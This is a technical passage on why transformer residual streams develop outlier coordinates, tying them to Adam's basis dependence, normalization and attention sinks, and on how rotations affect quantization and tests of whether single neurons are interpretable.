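If two weights have the gradient (3, 1), Adam's first step is (1, 1), leaving out the learning rate and the minus sign here and below. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41), so Adam's step is (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) on the original axes. Turning the axes has changed the direction in which Adam moves the weights. SGD's step is (3, 1) on the original axes and (2.83, −1.41) on the turned ones, which is the same step in different coordinates.

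Like ReLU, Adam treats each entry separately and nonlinearly, while a rotation mixes entries. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that no fixed nonlinear function applied entry by entry commutes with all rotations. Adam commutes only with reorderings of the axes and changes of sign, whereas SGD commutes with every rotation, even with momentum, which replaces the gradient with a weighted sum of past gradients.

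Singh demonstrated the difference between gradient descent and Adam by training two copies of a transformer that computed the same function, but with the queries and keys in each head of one copy rotated relative to those in the other. Under gradient descent, the copies stayed equivalent up to rounding. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as much as copies that differed by a perturbation of one part in ten million. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine the attention scores differed by 56 percent. The axes Adam uses can therefore affect both the function a model learns and the coordinates in which the model represents it.

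Suppose that the architecture and the distribution of initial weights treat all directions of the stream alike, and that the optimizer's steps rotate along with the weights. Then any trained model is exactly as likely as its rotated versions, and a coordinate can stand out only by chance. Consistent outliers therefore mean that at least one of these conditions fails, and Adam violates the one about the optimizer's steps.

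This does not explain why the outliers become so large. *Sliding Networks* (2026) works out a minimal case, a very wide network whose output is the average of products aᵢwᵢ, where each wᵢ is also a residual coordinate. All aᵢ and wᵢ start as independent Gaussian samples. If ε is zero, Adam's first step raises wᵢ by the learning rate η when aᵢ is positive and lowers it by η when aᵢ is negative. The coordinates then follow a mixture of two Gaussians centred on η and −η, so a single step makes their distribution non-Gaussian. But the mixture's kurtosis is slightly below the Gaussian value of 3, so large outliers must come from something that builds up over many steps.

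### Training with the axes changed

Training the same model with Adam and with SGD tests whether Adam causes the outliers. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD and momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only for a model this small. The result shows that the optimizer can determine whether outliers appear, but larger models might have other important causes that this one lacks. SGD also differs from Adam in ways other than how it treats the axes.

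Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *From Attention to Activation*. They trained 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 on web text and introduced an optimizer called OrthoAdam. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. This keeps everything about Adam except the match between its axes and those of the weights. All the models below had a normalization with a single scale and a slightly modified softmax. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

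| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (divides by √v but does not average the gradient) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times as long | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times as long | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

SGD with momentum reached a better perplexity than Adam, so poor training does not explain its low kurtosis. OrthoAdam is the more informative comparison because it removed the outliers while keeping separate step sizes. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced kurtosis for tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0 without hurting performance.

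Adam does benefit from the usual axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues ran Adam in randomly rotated parameter spaces. Rotating all parameters together slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16 percent and that of an image transformer by 96 percent. These rotations made the values of v more alike, so Adam gave the weights more similar step sizes. Rotating only among the weights that feed the same output neuron did not slow training. GPT-2 learned faster in axes computed from the gradients than in the usual ones. Maes and colleagues did not measure outliers.

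### Causes other than Adam

Kaul and colleagues' results show that changing Adam's axes is not always enough to keep kurtosis low. With OrthoAdam, kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 188 when they restored LayerNorm and to 381 when they used a normalization with a separate learned scale for each coordinate. These scales make the architecture depend on the choice of axes again. Restoring the ordinary softmax raised kurtosis to 323, which is harder to explain because softmax acts on attention scores, not on residual coordinates.

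The ordinary softmax makes each head's attention sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. Heads then tend to attend to the first token, whose activations become extreme. The modified softmax adds 1 to the denominator, so a head can attend to almost nothing. In Kaul and colleagues' longer runs with OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, kurtosis was 446 at the first token and averaged 20 across later tokens. The outliers at the first token therefore seem to have partly different causes from those found throughout the text.

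Normalization matters even without learned scales. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) removed the normalization layers from the stream and added other measures to keep training stable, but kept Adam. At 7 billion parameters, the modified model matched the ordinary model's loss. Its kurtosis peaked below 10, while the ordinary model's exceeded 600. They attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization and optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight separately.

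Their kurtosis is not the one defined above. They first compute each coordinate's root-mean-square value over many inputs, sⱼ, and then take K = average of sⱼ⁴ / (average of sⱼ²)². It is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and d if only one of the d coordinates is active. This version obeys an identity that suggests how outliers might grow. Let xₐ be the activation vector for input a, and cᵢ the list of coordinate i's values over all n inputs. If the average squared activation is 1, then

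n²d·K + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (cᵢ·cⱼ)² = Σₐ,ᵦ (xₐ·xᵦ)²

The right side is large when a layer's activations are similar for different inputs, so either K or the overlap between coordinates on the left must be large too. Rotating the stream leaves the right side unchanged and only shifts the total between the two terms on the left. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar activations. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam, which adjusts weights separately, tends to increase K, while an optimizer that mixes coordinates spreads the total over the overlaps. That paper tested this on image compression, so it supports the explanation for language models only indirectly.

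Adam's settings also affect outliers. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) proves that when gradients stay far below ε, Adam's steps approach −(η/ε)m, which is the same in every basis. A larger ε should therefore reduce outliers, and He and colleagues confirmed this. In the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ brought the peak kurtosis below 10 but slowed learning considerably. Lower learning rates also reduced outliers.

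### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

Several newer optimizers adapt their steps to whole weight matrices instead of single weights. Muon replaces the momentum matrix M with (MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M, which keeps its singular vectors but sets all of its nonzero singular values to 1. Shampoo rescales the gradient with matrices computed from past gradients. SOAP uses those matrices to choose new axes, runs Adam in them, and rotates the step back. Singh shows that rotating the weights rotates the steps of Muon and Shampoo in the same way.

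A model trained with Muon may still depend on the coordinate axes, because practitioners usually train some of its parameters with Adam. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that these are typically the embeddings and biases. The embeddings are the first vectors in the residual stream, so Adam still acts directly on the stream's coordinates.

Measurements of how the optimizer affects outliers do not agree. When He and colleagues replaced Adam with SOAP in a 125-million-parameter model, K fell from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity improved from 15.4 to 14.8. An optimizer similar to Shampoo also reduced outliers. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratio of the largest activation to the median one under six optimizers. Muon had the lowest ratio, but Shampoo had the highest, above AdamW, the common variant of Adam. Higher learning rates increased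 the ratio under every optimizer.

The two groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. Vlassis and colleagues reported the ratio near the end of the model, while He and colleagues averaged over the layers of the residual stream. Also, K detects whether the same coordinates are large for all tokens, which a high ratio for one token does not imply. Still, the conflicting results show that an optimizer whose steps rotate with the weights does not guarantee small outliers in practice.

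Changing the optimizer after pre-training has little effect on activation kurtosis. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam on eight tasks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and practically equal on the other two.

### Whether the special coordinates have a function

Even if outliers are a side effect of Adam, models may still use them. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce outliers, calls their extreme size mainly an optimization artifact, although it accepts that the directions involved carry meaning. It argues in part that rotating the basis removes the outliers without harming the model. But a rotation preserves lengths, so it can spread a large component along one direction over many coordinates without making it smaller. The rotation experiments therefore show that models don't need this component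 to lie along a coordinate axis, but not that they can do without it.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that the large values do have a function. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, a language model with 235 billion parameters, coordinate 1423 is large for most tokens, whatever the text. Such a coordinate carries little information about the input, but it affects all the others through normalization. Suppose a vector has 1,000 entries of size 1, so that its root-mean-square size is 1. Raising one entry to 100 increases this to about 3.3, and normalization then divides every entry by that amount. A model can therefore use a large coordinate to control the size of the others.

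The learned scales fit this explanation. In one model, the outlier was coordinate 304. The normalization multiplied it by as little as 0.004 after including it in the total size, so it added almost nothing directly to the next layer's input. When Qiu and colleagues capped residual activations at 100 during training, a 2-billion-parameter model failed to train, as it did with lower caps. A cap of 1,000 made training less stable and raised the final loss by 0.006. Some of this damage came from disrupted attention to the first token, but capping also slightly worsened a model with a different attention mechanism.

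They then added a small learned gate after each normalization, which gave the model another way to control these strengths. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 even though they still trained with Adam, and the loss improved by 0.006. Evidently, models can use the outliers but do not need them if the architecture includes an alternative.

This account is compatible with the experiments on Adam, because an outlier's size and its alignment with an axis can have different causes. Controlling the total length requires a large component in some direction, but any direction would work. Adam can explain why that direction lies along an axis. Separate learned scales for each coordinate are another reason, since they can suppress a large coordinate after normalization but cannot selectively suppress a direction spread over all coordinates. This may be why the outliers returned under OrthoAdam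 when these scales were restored.

Special coordinates can also have a function that is easier to interpret. In one model of about GPT-2's size, with 768 residual coordinates, coordinate 275 represented uncertainty about the next token. If the residual stream points entirely in that coordinate's negative direction, the model predicts each token with roughly its overall frequency in the training text. Neurons that respond to ambiguous contexts can lower the coordinate's value, and neurons that detect a particular fact can raise it.

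This role came from a random starting value. The embedding of " the", which makes up 3.4 percent of the training text, began with −3.72 in coordinate 275. Because the token is so common, the coordinate's average over the text was −0.22, unusually far from zero. The first training step associated negative values in that coordinate with the tokens that often follow " the", many of which are common in other contexts too. At the second step, the MLP layers pushed the coordinate further down for 98 percent of inputs, which strengthened the association again.

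The starting value cannot be the whole explanation. The embedding of " the" began as a random direction, and coordinate 275 accounted for only about 2 percent of its squared length. By the symmetry argument above, an optimizer that ignores the axes would not favour that coordinate over the rest of the direction. Even after training, the function was divided among coordinates 275, 360 and 573. Coordinate 360 was more specific to the starts of documents and coordinate 573 to the middles of words. None of the other 765 coordinates showed the same pattern.

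## Outlier dimensions and quantization

Outlier dimensions first drew attention because they interfere with quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. Most models use 16 bits per number, enough for tens of thousands of values. Eight bits allow 256 values, and four bits allow only 16.

The most common scheme, absmax quantization, finds the largest absolute value in a group of numbers and divides the range from zero to that value into equal steps. There are 127 steps on each side of zero with 8 bits, and seven with 4 bits. The scheme stores each number as the nearest whole number of steps, and stores the step size, or scale, once for the whole group. The numbers share a scale because storing a separate one for each would take up the space that quantization is meant to save.

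Suppose the group is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 60). With 8 bits, the step is 60/127, or 0.47, and the stored numbers are recovered as (0.47, −0.47, 0, 60). The outlier is exact, but the second entry is wrong by more than half its size and the third is rounded to 0. Without the 60, the step would have been 0.004.

Rounding treats each entry separately, as ReLU and Adam do, so its effect depends on the axes. A Hadamard matrix is a rotation whose entries all have the same size, 1/√d, and differ only in sign. For four dimensions, one such matrix is ½ times

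(1, 1, 1, 1)

(1, −1, 1, −1)

(1, 1, −1, −1)

(1, −1, −1, 1)

The rotation turns the example into (30.2, −29.5, −30.0, 30.3). The largest entry is now 30.3, so the rounding step halves to 0.24. Rounding these numbers and rotating them back gives (0.48, −0.24, 0.24, 60.12). None of the small entries is lost to rounding, but the large one now has a small error.

The gain grows with the number of dimensions d, because a Hadamard matrix spreads a single outlier evenly and reduces its size by a factor of √d. That factor is 2 in the example and 64 in a stream with 4,096 coordinates. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes the gain by the ratio of the largest entry to the root-mean-square entry. For a vector dominated by one entry, a random rotation reduces this ratio from the order of √d to the order of √(log d). With 4,096 coordinates, the ratio falls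 from at most 64 to typically a little under 4. Each extra bit halves the quantization step, so in this extreme case the rotation improves precision about as much as four extra bits would.

### Keeping the outliers or rescaling them

A separate scale for each coordinate would also limit the damage, but it doesn't suit integer matrix multiplication. Each output is a sum over coordinates, Σₖ xₖwₖ. The hardware can compute this sum with small integers and apply the scales afterward only if every term has the same scale. The scale can therefore vary by token but not by coordinate.

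Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, measured how outliers affect ordinary 8-bit quantization. Quantizing a 13-billion-parameter model this way raised its perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, which was worse than the 14.59 of a quantized model half the size. Using separate scales for each token and each output column reduced perplexity only to 16.48. They then multiplied the coordinates with values of 6 or more in 16 bits and the rest in 8 bits, and added the results, which brought perplexity back to 12.45. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, at most seven coordinates needed 16 bits, so more than 99.9 percent of the values stayed in 8 bits. The method also preserved the accuracy of a 175-billion-parameter model, which ordinary 8-bit rounding had reduced to chance level.

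Handling a few coordinates separately complicates the computation, and most later methods avoid it. *SmoothQuant* (2022) divides each activation coordinate by its own factor and multiplies the corresponding weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged. Dividing the fourth entry of the example by 10 would turn 60 into 6 and shrink the step tenfold, but the corresponding weights would become ten times larger and could become outliers. SmoothQuant therefore chooses factors that balance the range of the activations against that of the weights. This works well at 8 bits, but *DFRot* (2024) points out that rescaling only transfers the outliers to the weights, and no choice of factors works well if the outliers are large enough.

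### Rotating the outliers away

LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant both work in the model's existing coordinates. QuaRot changes them, using the same invariance that Ashkboos and colleagues used to delete coordinates in SliceGPT. It multiplies a Hadamard matrix with random signs into all the weights that read from or write to the residual stream, which adds no computation when the model runs.

Some rotations inside the layers add computation at run time, because they cannot be merged into the weights where the architecture restricts changes of basis. QuaRot rotates the neuron activations each time the model runs and builds the inverse into the down projection. It also rotates queries and keys at run time, after the rotary position encoding. Inside the layers, only the rotation of the values within each head adds no computation at run time.

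Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *SpinQuant* that rotation reduced the kurtosis of activations in LLaMA-2 7B from more than 200 in many layers to about 3 in every layer. But when they quantized the model to 4 bits after each of 100 random rotations, the best rotation beat the worst by 13 percentage points in average accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks. Even random Hadamard matrices differed by as much as 6 points. Low kurtosis therefore does not guarantee low quantization error. SpinQuant learns the rotation by minimizing the quantized model's loss on 800 text samples, which brought accuracy to 64.0 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for the original model.

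The following perplexities are for LLaMA models with weights, activations, and stored keys and values all in 4 bits. Jokar takes them from the paper that introduced FlatQuant, which replaces the rotation with a learned invertible matrix.

| Method | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 70B | LLaMA-3 8B | LLaMA-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 5.47 | 3.32 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| SmoothQuant (rescaling) | 83.12 | 26.01 | 210.19 | 9.60 |
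| QuaRot (fixed rotation) | 6.10 | 3.79 | 8.16 | 6.60 |
| SpinQuant (learned rotation) | 5.96 | 3.70 | 7.39 | 6.21 |
| FlatQuant (learned invertible matrix) | 5.78 | 3.54 | 6.90 | 3.77 |

The comparison favors the rotations somewhat, because every method except SmoothQuant used GPTQ, a rounding procedure that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. But even with plain rounding, QuaRot's perplexity on LLaMA-2 7B was 8.56, about a tenth of SmoothQuant's. Jokar attributes part of FlatQuant's lead to learned limits that cut off extreme values, so the choice of matrix does not explain all of it.

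Removing outliers by rotation evidently doesn't remove every obstacle to 4-bit arithmetic. With QuaRot, LLaMA-3 70B's average accuracy on six tasks fell from 79.9 to 69.2 percent, whereas LLaMA-2 70B lost only about one point.

### Number formats with small blocks

Recent hardware supports 4-bit formats that give a separate scale to each small block of neighboring coordinates. Within a block, a number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times the scale, or the negative of one of these. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales, while NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and allows more closely spaced scales. In both formats, an outlier can reduce precision only for the other values in its block.

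In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025) tested whether rotation still helps. They quantized the weights and activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by plain rounding, with and without Hadamard rotations of small blocks of coordinates. The unquantized model averaged 78.9 percent on four benchmarks.

| Format | Numbers per scale | Plain rounding | With rotation in blocks |
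|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit integers | 32 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 74.7 | 74.1 |

The loss for NVFP4 is small, about twice the variation between repeated runs, but it agrees with the theoretical analysis. Without rotation, the largest number in a block sets the scale and keeps almost its exact value, as the 60 did in the example, whereas after rotation it shares the rounding error of the whole block. Heavy-tailed numbers have a lower average error than Gaussian ones in small blocks and a higher one in large blocks. Rotation makes the numbers more Gaussian, so it should help only if the blocks are large enough. MXFP4 benefits partly because its coarse scales cannot preserve the largest number precisely even without rotation.

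Rotating across all the coordinates can seriously reduce accuracy. When Egiazarian and colleagues applied QuaRot to the MXFP4 model, accuracy fell to 62.9 percent, well below the result with plain rounding. Such a rotation can spread an outlier's magnitude into blocks that previously held only small values, although Jokar considers it unexplained why rotation inside blocks performs differently. *BATQuant* (2026) found that even rotation inside blocks can leave a block's values in two clusters, which wastes the grid points between them, as in the four-dimensional example, where every entry is close to either 30 or −30 after rotation. Egiazarian and colleagues got the best MXFP4 result, 73.7 percent, by combining block rotations with a version of GPTQ adapted to the format.

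Later work mostly agrees that rotation suits MXFP4 better than NVFP4. *ReQAT* (2026) uses block rotation when training models for MXFP4 but omits it for NVFP4. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) rotates only in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. *FLAMIA* (2026) tested 4-bit attention with outliers in the keys and measured output accuracy by cosine similarity. Rotation raised the similarity from 0.749 to 0.816 in MXFP4 but lowered it from 0.937 to 0.857 in NVFP4. During training, however, rotation's effect was too small to distinguish from random variation.

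Several large models released in 4-bit form do not rotate their weights. Jokar's examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which keep sensitive parts such as attention in higher precision. Kimi's developers also trained it with quantization in place so it could adapt to the rounding. DeepSeek's 4-bit release rotates one set of activations, the queries and keys it uses to select which earlier tokens to attend to.

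These results make it hard to infer meaning from the axes that suit quantization. Rotating the same keys makes them easier to quantize in one format and harder in another, although the rotation leaves the exact attention scores unchanged. The best axes for quantization depend on the rounding rule and the block size, which are unrelated to what the model has learned.

### Training models without outliers

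A model that never developed outliers would not need a rotation. One earlier approach to preventing them changed the softmax in the attention layers. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (Liao and Monz, 2024) presents an improved version that also works for models trained to predict the next token.

He et al. tested whether their changes to the normalization and the optimizer made models easier to quantize. They trained 125-million-parameter models and rounded the weights and activations to 8 bits. Rounding raised perplexity from 16.0 to 63.4 in the standard design trained with Adam, but only from 14.71 to 14.87 in their design without the usual normalization, trained with SOAP. With SOAP and the standard normalization, perplexity rose by 1.6.

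Kurtosis predicted much, but not all, of this damage. In the standard design, a larger ε in Adam lowered the kurtosis from 61 to 44, yet perplexity after quantization rose from 59 to 216. In one run, a design with gated attention had a kurtosis of 29, and quantization raised its perplexity by only about two points.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) scaled up this approach in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using the Muon optimizer, normalization with a single scale, and a learned matrix after the embeddings that spreads large values across coordinates. The model's activations had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, and training took only 2 percent longer.

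The project's code page, *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), also lists versions with only some of the changes, trained on 100 billion tokens. With Adam and none of the changes, excess kurtosis was 1,819, and perplexity after 4-bit quantization was about 80,000. With Muon for every parameter but neither of the other changes, excess kurtosis was still 361, and the quantized model was just as unusable. Adding a Hadamard rotation lowered the Muon model's perplexity to 24.8, but the Adam model's was still about 30,000. Changing the optimizer was therefore not enough to remove the outliers, although it did make rotation effective. Rotation's failure on the Adam model also shows that QuaRot's success with the LLaMA models does not extend to every model with outliers.

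### Massive activations and attention sinks

The outliers that Dettmers and colleagues studied affect about three quarters of the tokens in larger models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes more extreme outliers that occur at only a few tokens and can be 100,000 times larger than other values. In LLaMA-2 7B, these massive activations occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break, and their values hardly depend on the text.

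Massive activations seem to form at a specific point in the model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that they appear abruptly in one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traced them to a single coordinate of the input to one MLP layer. Once that coordinate passes a certain value, the layer's output contains massive activations.

Normalization connects outlier dimensions to attention sinks, the tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 coordinates, two of which are 1,000 while the others are about 1. Its root-mean-square size is about 22. After normalization, the two large coordinates are about 45 and the rest about 0.05, so almost nothing remains of what distinguished this token from others. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that normalization turns such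 tokens into sparse, nearly constant vectors, which allows attention sinks to form. Nearly constant inputs produce nearly constant keys, and heads can learn queries that match them. *House of Cards* (2024) found that queries tended to point in a similar direction to these tokens' keys and away from other tokens' keys.

A head that attends to such a token also copies its value vector, which is nearly constant too. Sun and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as bias terms that let the model add a fixed vector to the output of attention. These activations are very large and the model depends on them, yet they carry almost no information about the text.

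### Inferring importance from size

In the rounding example, the outlier came through intact and its neighbors were lost. Dettmers and colleagues likewise attribute the failure of 8-bit quantization mainly to small values that become zero. When such rounding damages a model, the damage is evidence that the model needs its ordinary coordinates. The outliers that make a model hard to quantize are therefore not necessarily the coordinates that matter most, and the damage reveals little about what they represent.

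Ablation gives more direct evidence because it tests what the model uses. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few outlier dimensions, which changed less than 0.0001 percent of the parameters, severely disrupted models of the BERT family. The effect varied in four other models, including GPT-2. In the larger models that Dettmers and colleagues studied, setting at most seven outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for seven random dimensions.

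These comparisons change the vector by very different amounts. If one entry is 60 and the other 4,095 are 1, setting the large entry to zero removes 47 percent of the squared length, while setting seven of the others to zero removes 0.09 percent. Removing the large entry also makes the others larger after normalization, so part of the damage may come from this rescaling. *BERT Busters* attributes the disruption to an interaction between large normalization scales and biases, rather than to size alone. Still, a fairer control would change the vector by the same length in a random direction.

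The result of such an ablation also depends on the basis. After a rotation like QuaRot's, setting any single coordinate to zero removes little of the large component. An experimenter who ablated one coordinate at a time might conclude that the rotated model has no critical coordinates, although it computes the same function as the original. The model still depends on a direction, which is easy to find in the original coordinates.

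Setting a coordinate to zero also cannot show whether its value carries information or is a constant that the rest of the model depends on. Replacing a massive activation with its average should do little harm, because its value is almost constant. Comparing the two ablations would show whether the model needs information about the input from that coordinate or only a large value.

Some outlier dimensions have a role that people can describe. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied those in the last layer of several language models. Ablating them greatly affected predictions, while ablating the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percent. When the researchers kept only the outlier dimensions, the models predicted far fewer different tokens, mainly common words such as "the", "and" and "in". These dimensions therefore seem to favor frequent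 words, which are reasonable default guesses. The change in predictions supports this interpretation, which the size of the coordinates alone would not have suggested.

Large values can also mislead researchers who compare activations. The standard measure, cosine similarity, is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 60) and (−0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 60) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, although their first three entries are exact opposites. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate such measures in real models. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens from the start of a text had an average similarity above 0.99, whatever the tokens were, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens at other positions. The rogue dimensions responded especially to periods and to the first position, so a high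 similarity may reflect punctuation or position instead of meaning.

Rotation cannot correct this distortion because it preserves all lengths and angles. The two example vectors still have a similarity of 0.9998 after the Hadamard rotation, even though no single coordinate stands out. A model with a kurtosis of 3 can therefore have the same problem without a visible outlier. Subtracting the average vector before comparing helps in any basis if the large component is constant. In the example, this removes the 60 from both vectors, and their similarity becomes −1. If the component varies from token to token, part of it remains and can still dominate the comparison.

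## Comparing neurons with random directions

The size of a coordinate's values reveals little about its meaning, so researchers who want to interpret single neurons look at what the neurons respond to. They often find a pattern. For example, a neuron's strongest inputs may all show dogs. But if a random direction in the same layer gives an equally clear pattern, the clarity doesn't depend on the neuron's axis. Researchers can test this by repeating the analysis after rotating the axes at random.

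### How the rotation test works

The test works with any measure that examines coordinates one at a time. A researcher records a layer's activations for many inputs, applies the measure, multiplies every activation vector by a random rotation Q, and applies the measure again. One can draw Q without favoring any direction by filling a square matrix with Gaussian random numbers, then adjusting its columns to be perpendicular and have length 1.

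Multiplying by Qᵀ restores the original activations, so both versions contain the same information. If the measure gives clearly different results, the difference must come from the axes. The kurtosis test for the residual stream works this way, and Bird's comparison of an activation function's axes with random directions is similar.

A higher score on the original axes shows that they differ from typical directions in whatever the measure detects, but not that they are the best directions to interpret. If a layer holds features in superposition, the features' own directions might score higher than neurons and random directions. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because in a high-dimensional layer they are nearly perpendicular to any particular feature.

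Equal scores for neurons and random directions are harder to interpret. The axes may be no more meaningful than other directions, or the measure may be too lenient, since people can find a pattern in almost any set of examples. It helps to test the measure on randomly chosen inputs, which should score low, and on a layer whose features are known to lie along the axes, which should score high.

### The early conflict over image networks

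*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) compared units with random directions in image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most activated each unit, and at the images whose activation vectors had the largest dot product with each random direction. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one unit responded most to digits with a round lower stroke, and one random direction to digits with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, a classifier trained on photographs, random directions also seemed as meaningful as units. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. They judged the images by eye and reported no scores.

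Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgment with a count. They used images in which people had labeled objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, mostly pixel by pixel. For each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, they marked the image regions where the unit was in the top 0.5 percent of its activations. They then compared these regions with every labeled concept:

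IoU = pixels in both the marked regions and the concept / pixels in at least one of them

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio, the intersection over union computed across the whole dataset, exceeded 0.04. The layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

A random rotation reduced this number by 80 percent, and partial rotations reduced it less. The network's accuracy could not change, because the next layer can undo the rotation with Qᵀ. Bau and colleagues concluded that a representation's interpretability depends on the axes and is separate from its usefulness for the task. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also found that units were significantly more interpretable than expected for an arbitrary basis.

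The threshold of 0.04 is low. If the marked regions and the concept cover the same number of pixels, only about 8 percent of each needs to overlap, so a detector can still be polysemantic. The score also counts each concept only once, so part of the 80 percent drop may come from several rotated directions detecting the same concept. But the same rules applied before and after the rotation, and the drop is too large to dismiss.

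The two results are compatible, because a few top images can look consistent even along a direction that mixes all the neurons. Suppose each of 256 neurons responds with strength 1 to a different rare feature, and no image contains more than one of these features. A random direction has a weight of roughly 1/16, positive or negative, on a typical neuron, and its largest positive weight is about 0.18. The images that score highest along this direction all show the feature with the largest weight, so someone who looked at the top ten would think the direction had a single meaning. But the feature with the second-largest weight scores about 0.16, and about half of the 256 features activate the direction to some degree.

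Bau and colleagues' score uses many more activations than the top ten, and it falls when a unit misses parts of the images where the concept is present. It is therefore better at detecting units that respond to a mixture of concepts, but it covers only concepts that someone has labeled.

### Patterns that depend on the dataset

Top examples can also mislead because they depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the vector that BERT's final layer computes for a special token at the start of each sentence. They call the vector's 768 entries neurons, but in this report's terms these are residual coordinates. Among questions from Quora, those that scored highest on coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. The highest-scoring sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from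 novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Each set contained the top sentences for a coordinate, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators, who did not know which sets were random, both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for coordinates, 82 percent of those for random directions, and 14 percent of the random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but coordinates were no more likely to show them than random directions were. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

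Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often close to each other and have something in common. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a given direction therefore lie in a different region for each dataset. A third cause was that annotators differed considerably in how readily they found patterns.

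Some directions had a consistent relation to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by their value on a coordinate and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of coordinate-word pairs had such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. In all four datasets, 1.9 percent of pairs had one, far more than chance would produce.

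The invariance argument predicts that coordinates of the residual stream will be no more interpretable than random directions, so that result is only weak evidence about the neurons inside MLP layers. The dependence on the dataset is a more general problem. A rotation test on a single dataset cannot detect it, because an axis might be more interpretable than random directions on that dataset and still respond to something else in other texts.

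### Whether separate training runs find the same neurons

If an elementwise nonlinearity makes training put particular features on single neurons, two networks trained from different random starts might develop the same neurons in a different order. *Convergent Learning* (2015) tested whether reordering the units of one network could match each of them to a unit of the other. This test needs no labels or human judgment, so it also covers neurons that nobody can describe.

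Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, first studied a single network, a small image classifier with 92 percent accuracy. They rotated the input to the first layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, then did the same with the second layer, and so on. Bau and colleagues had instead rotated recorded activations, which later weights can always undo.

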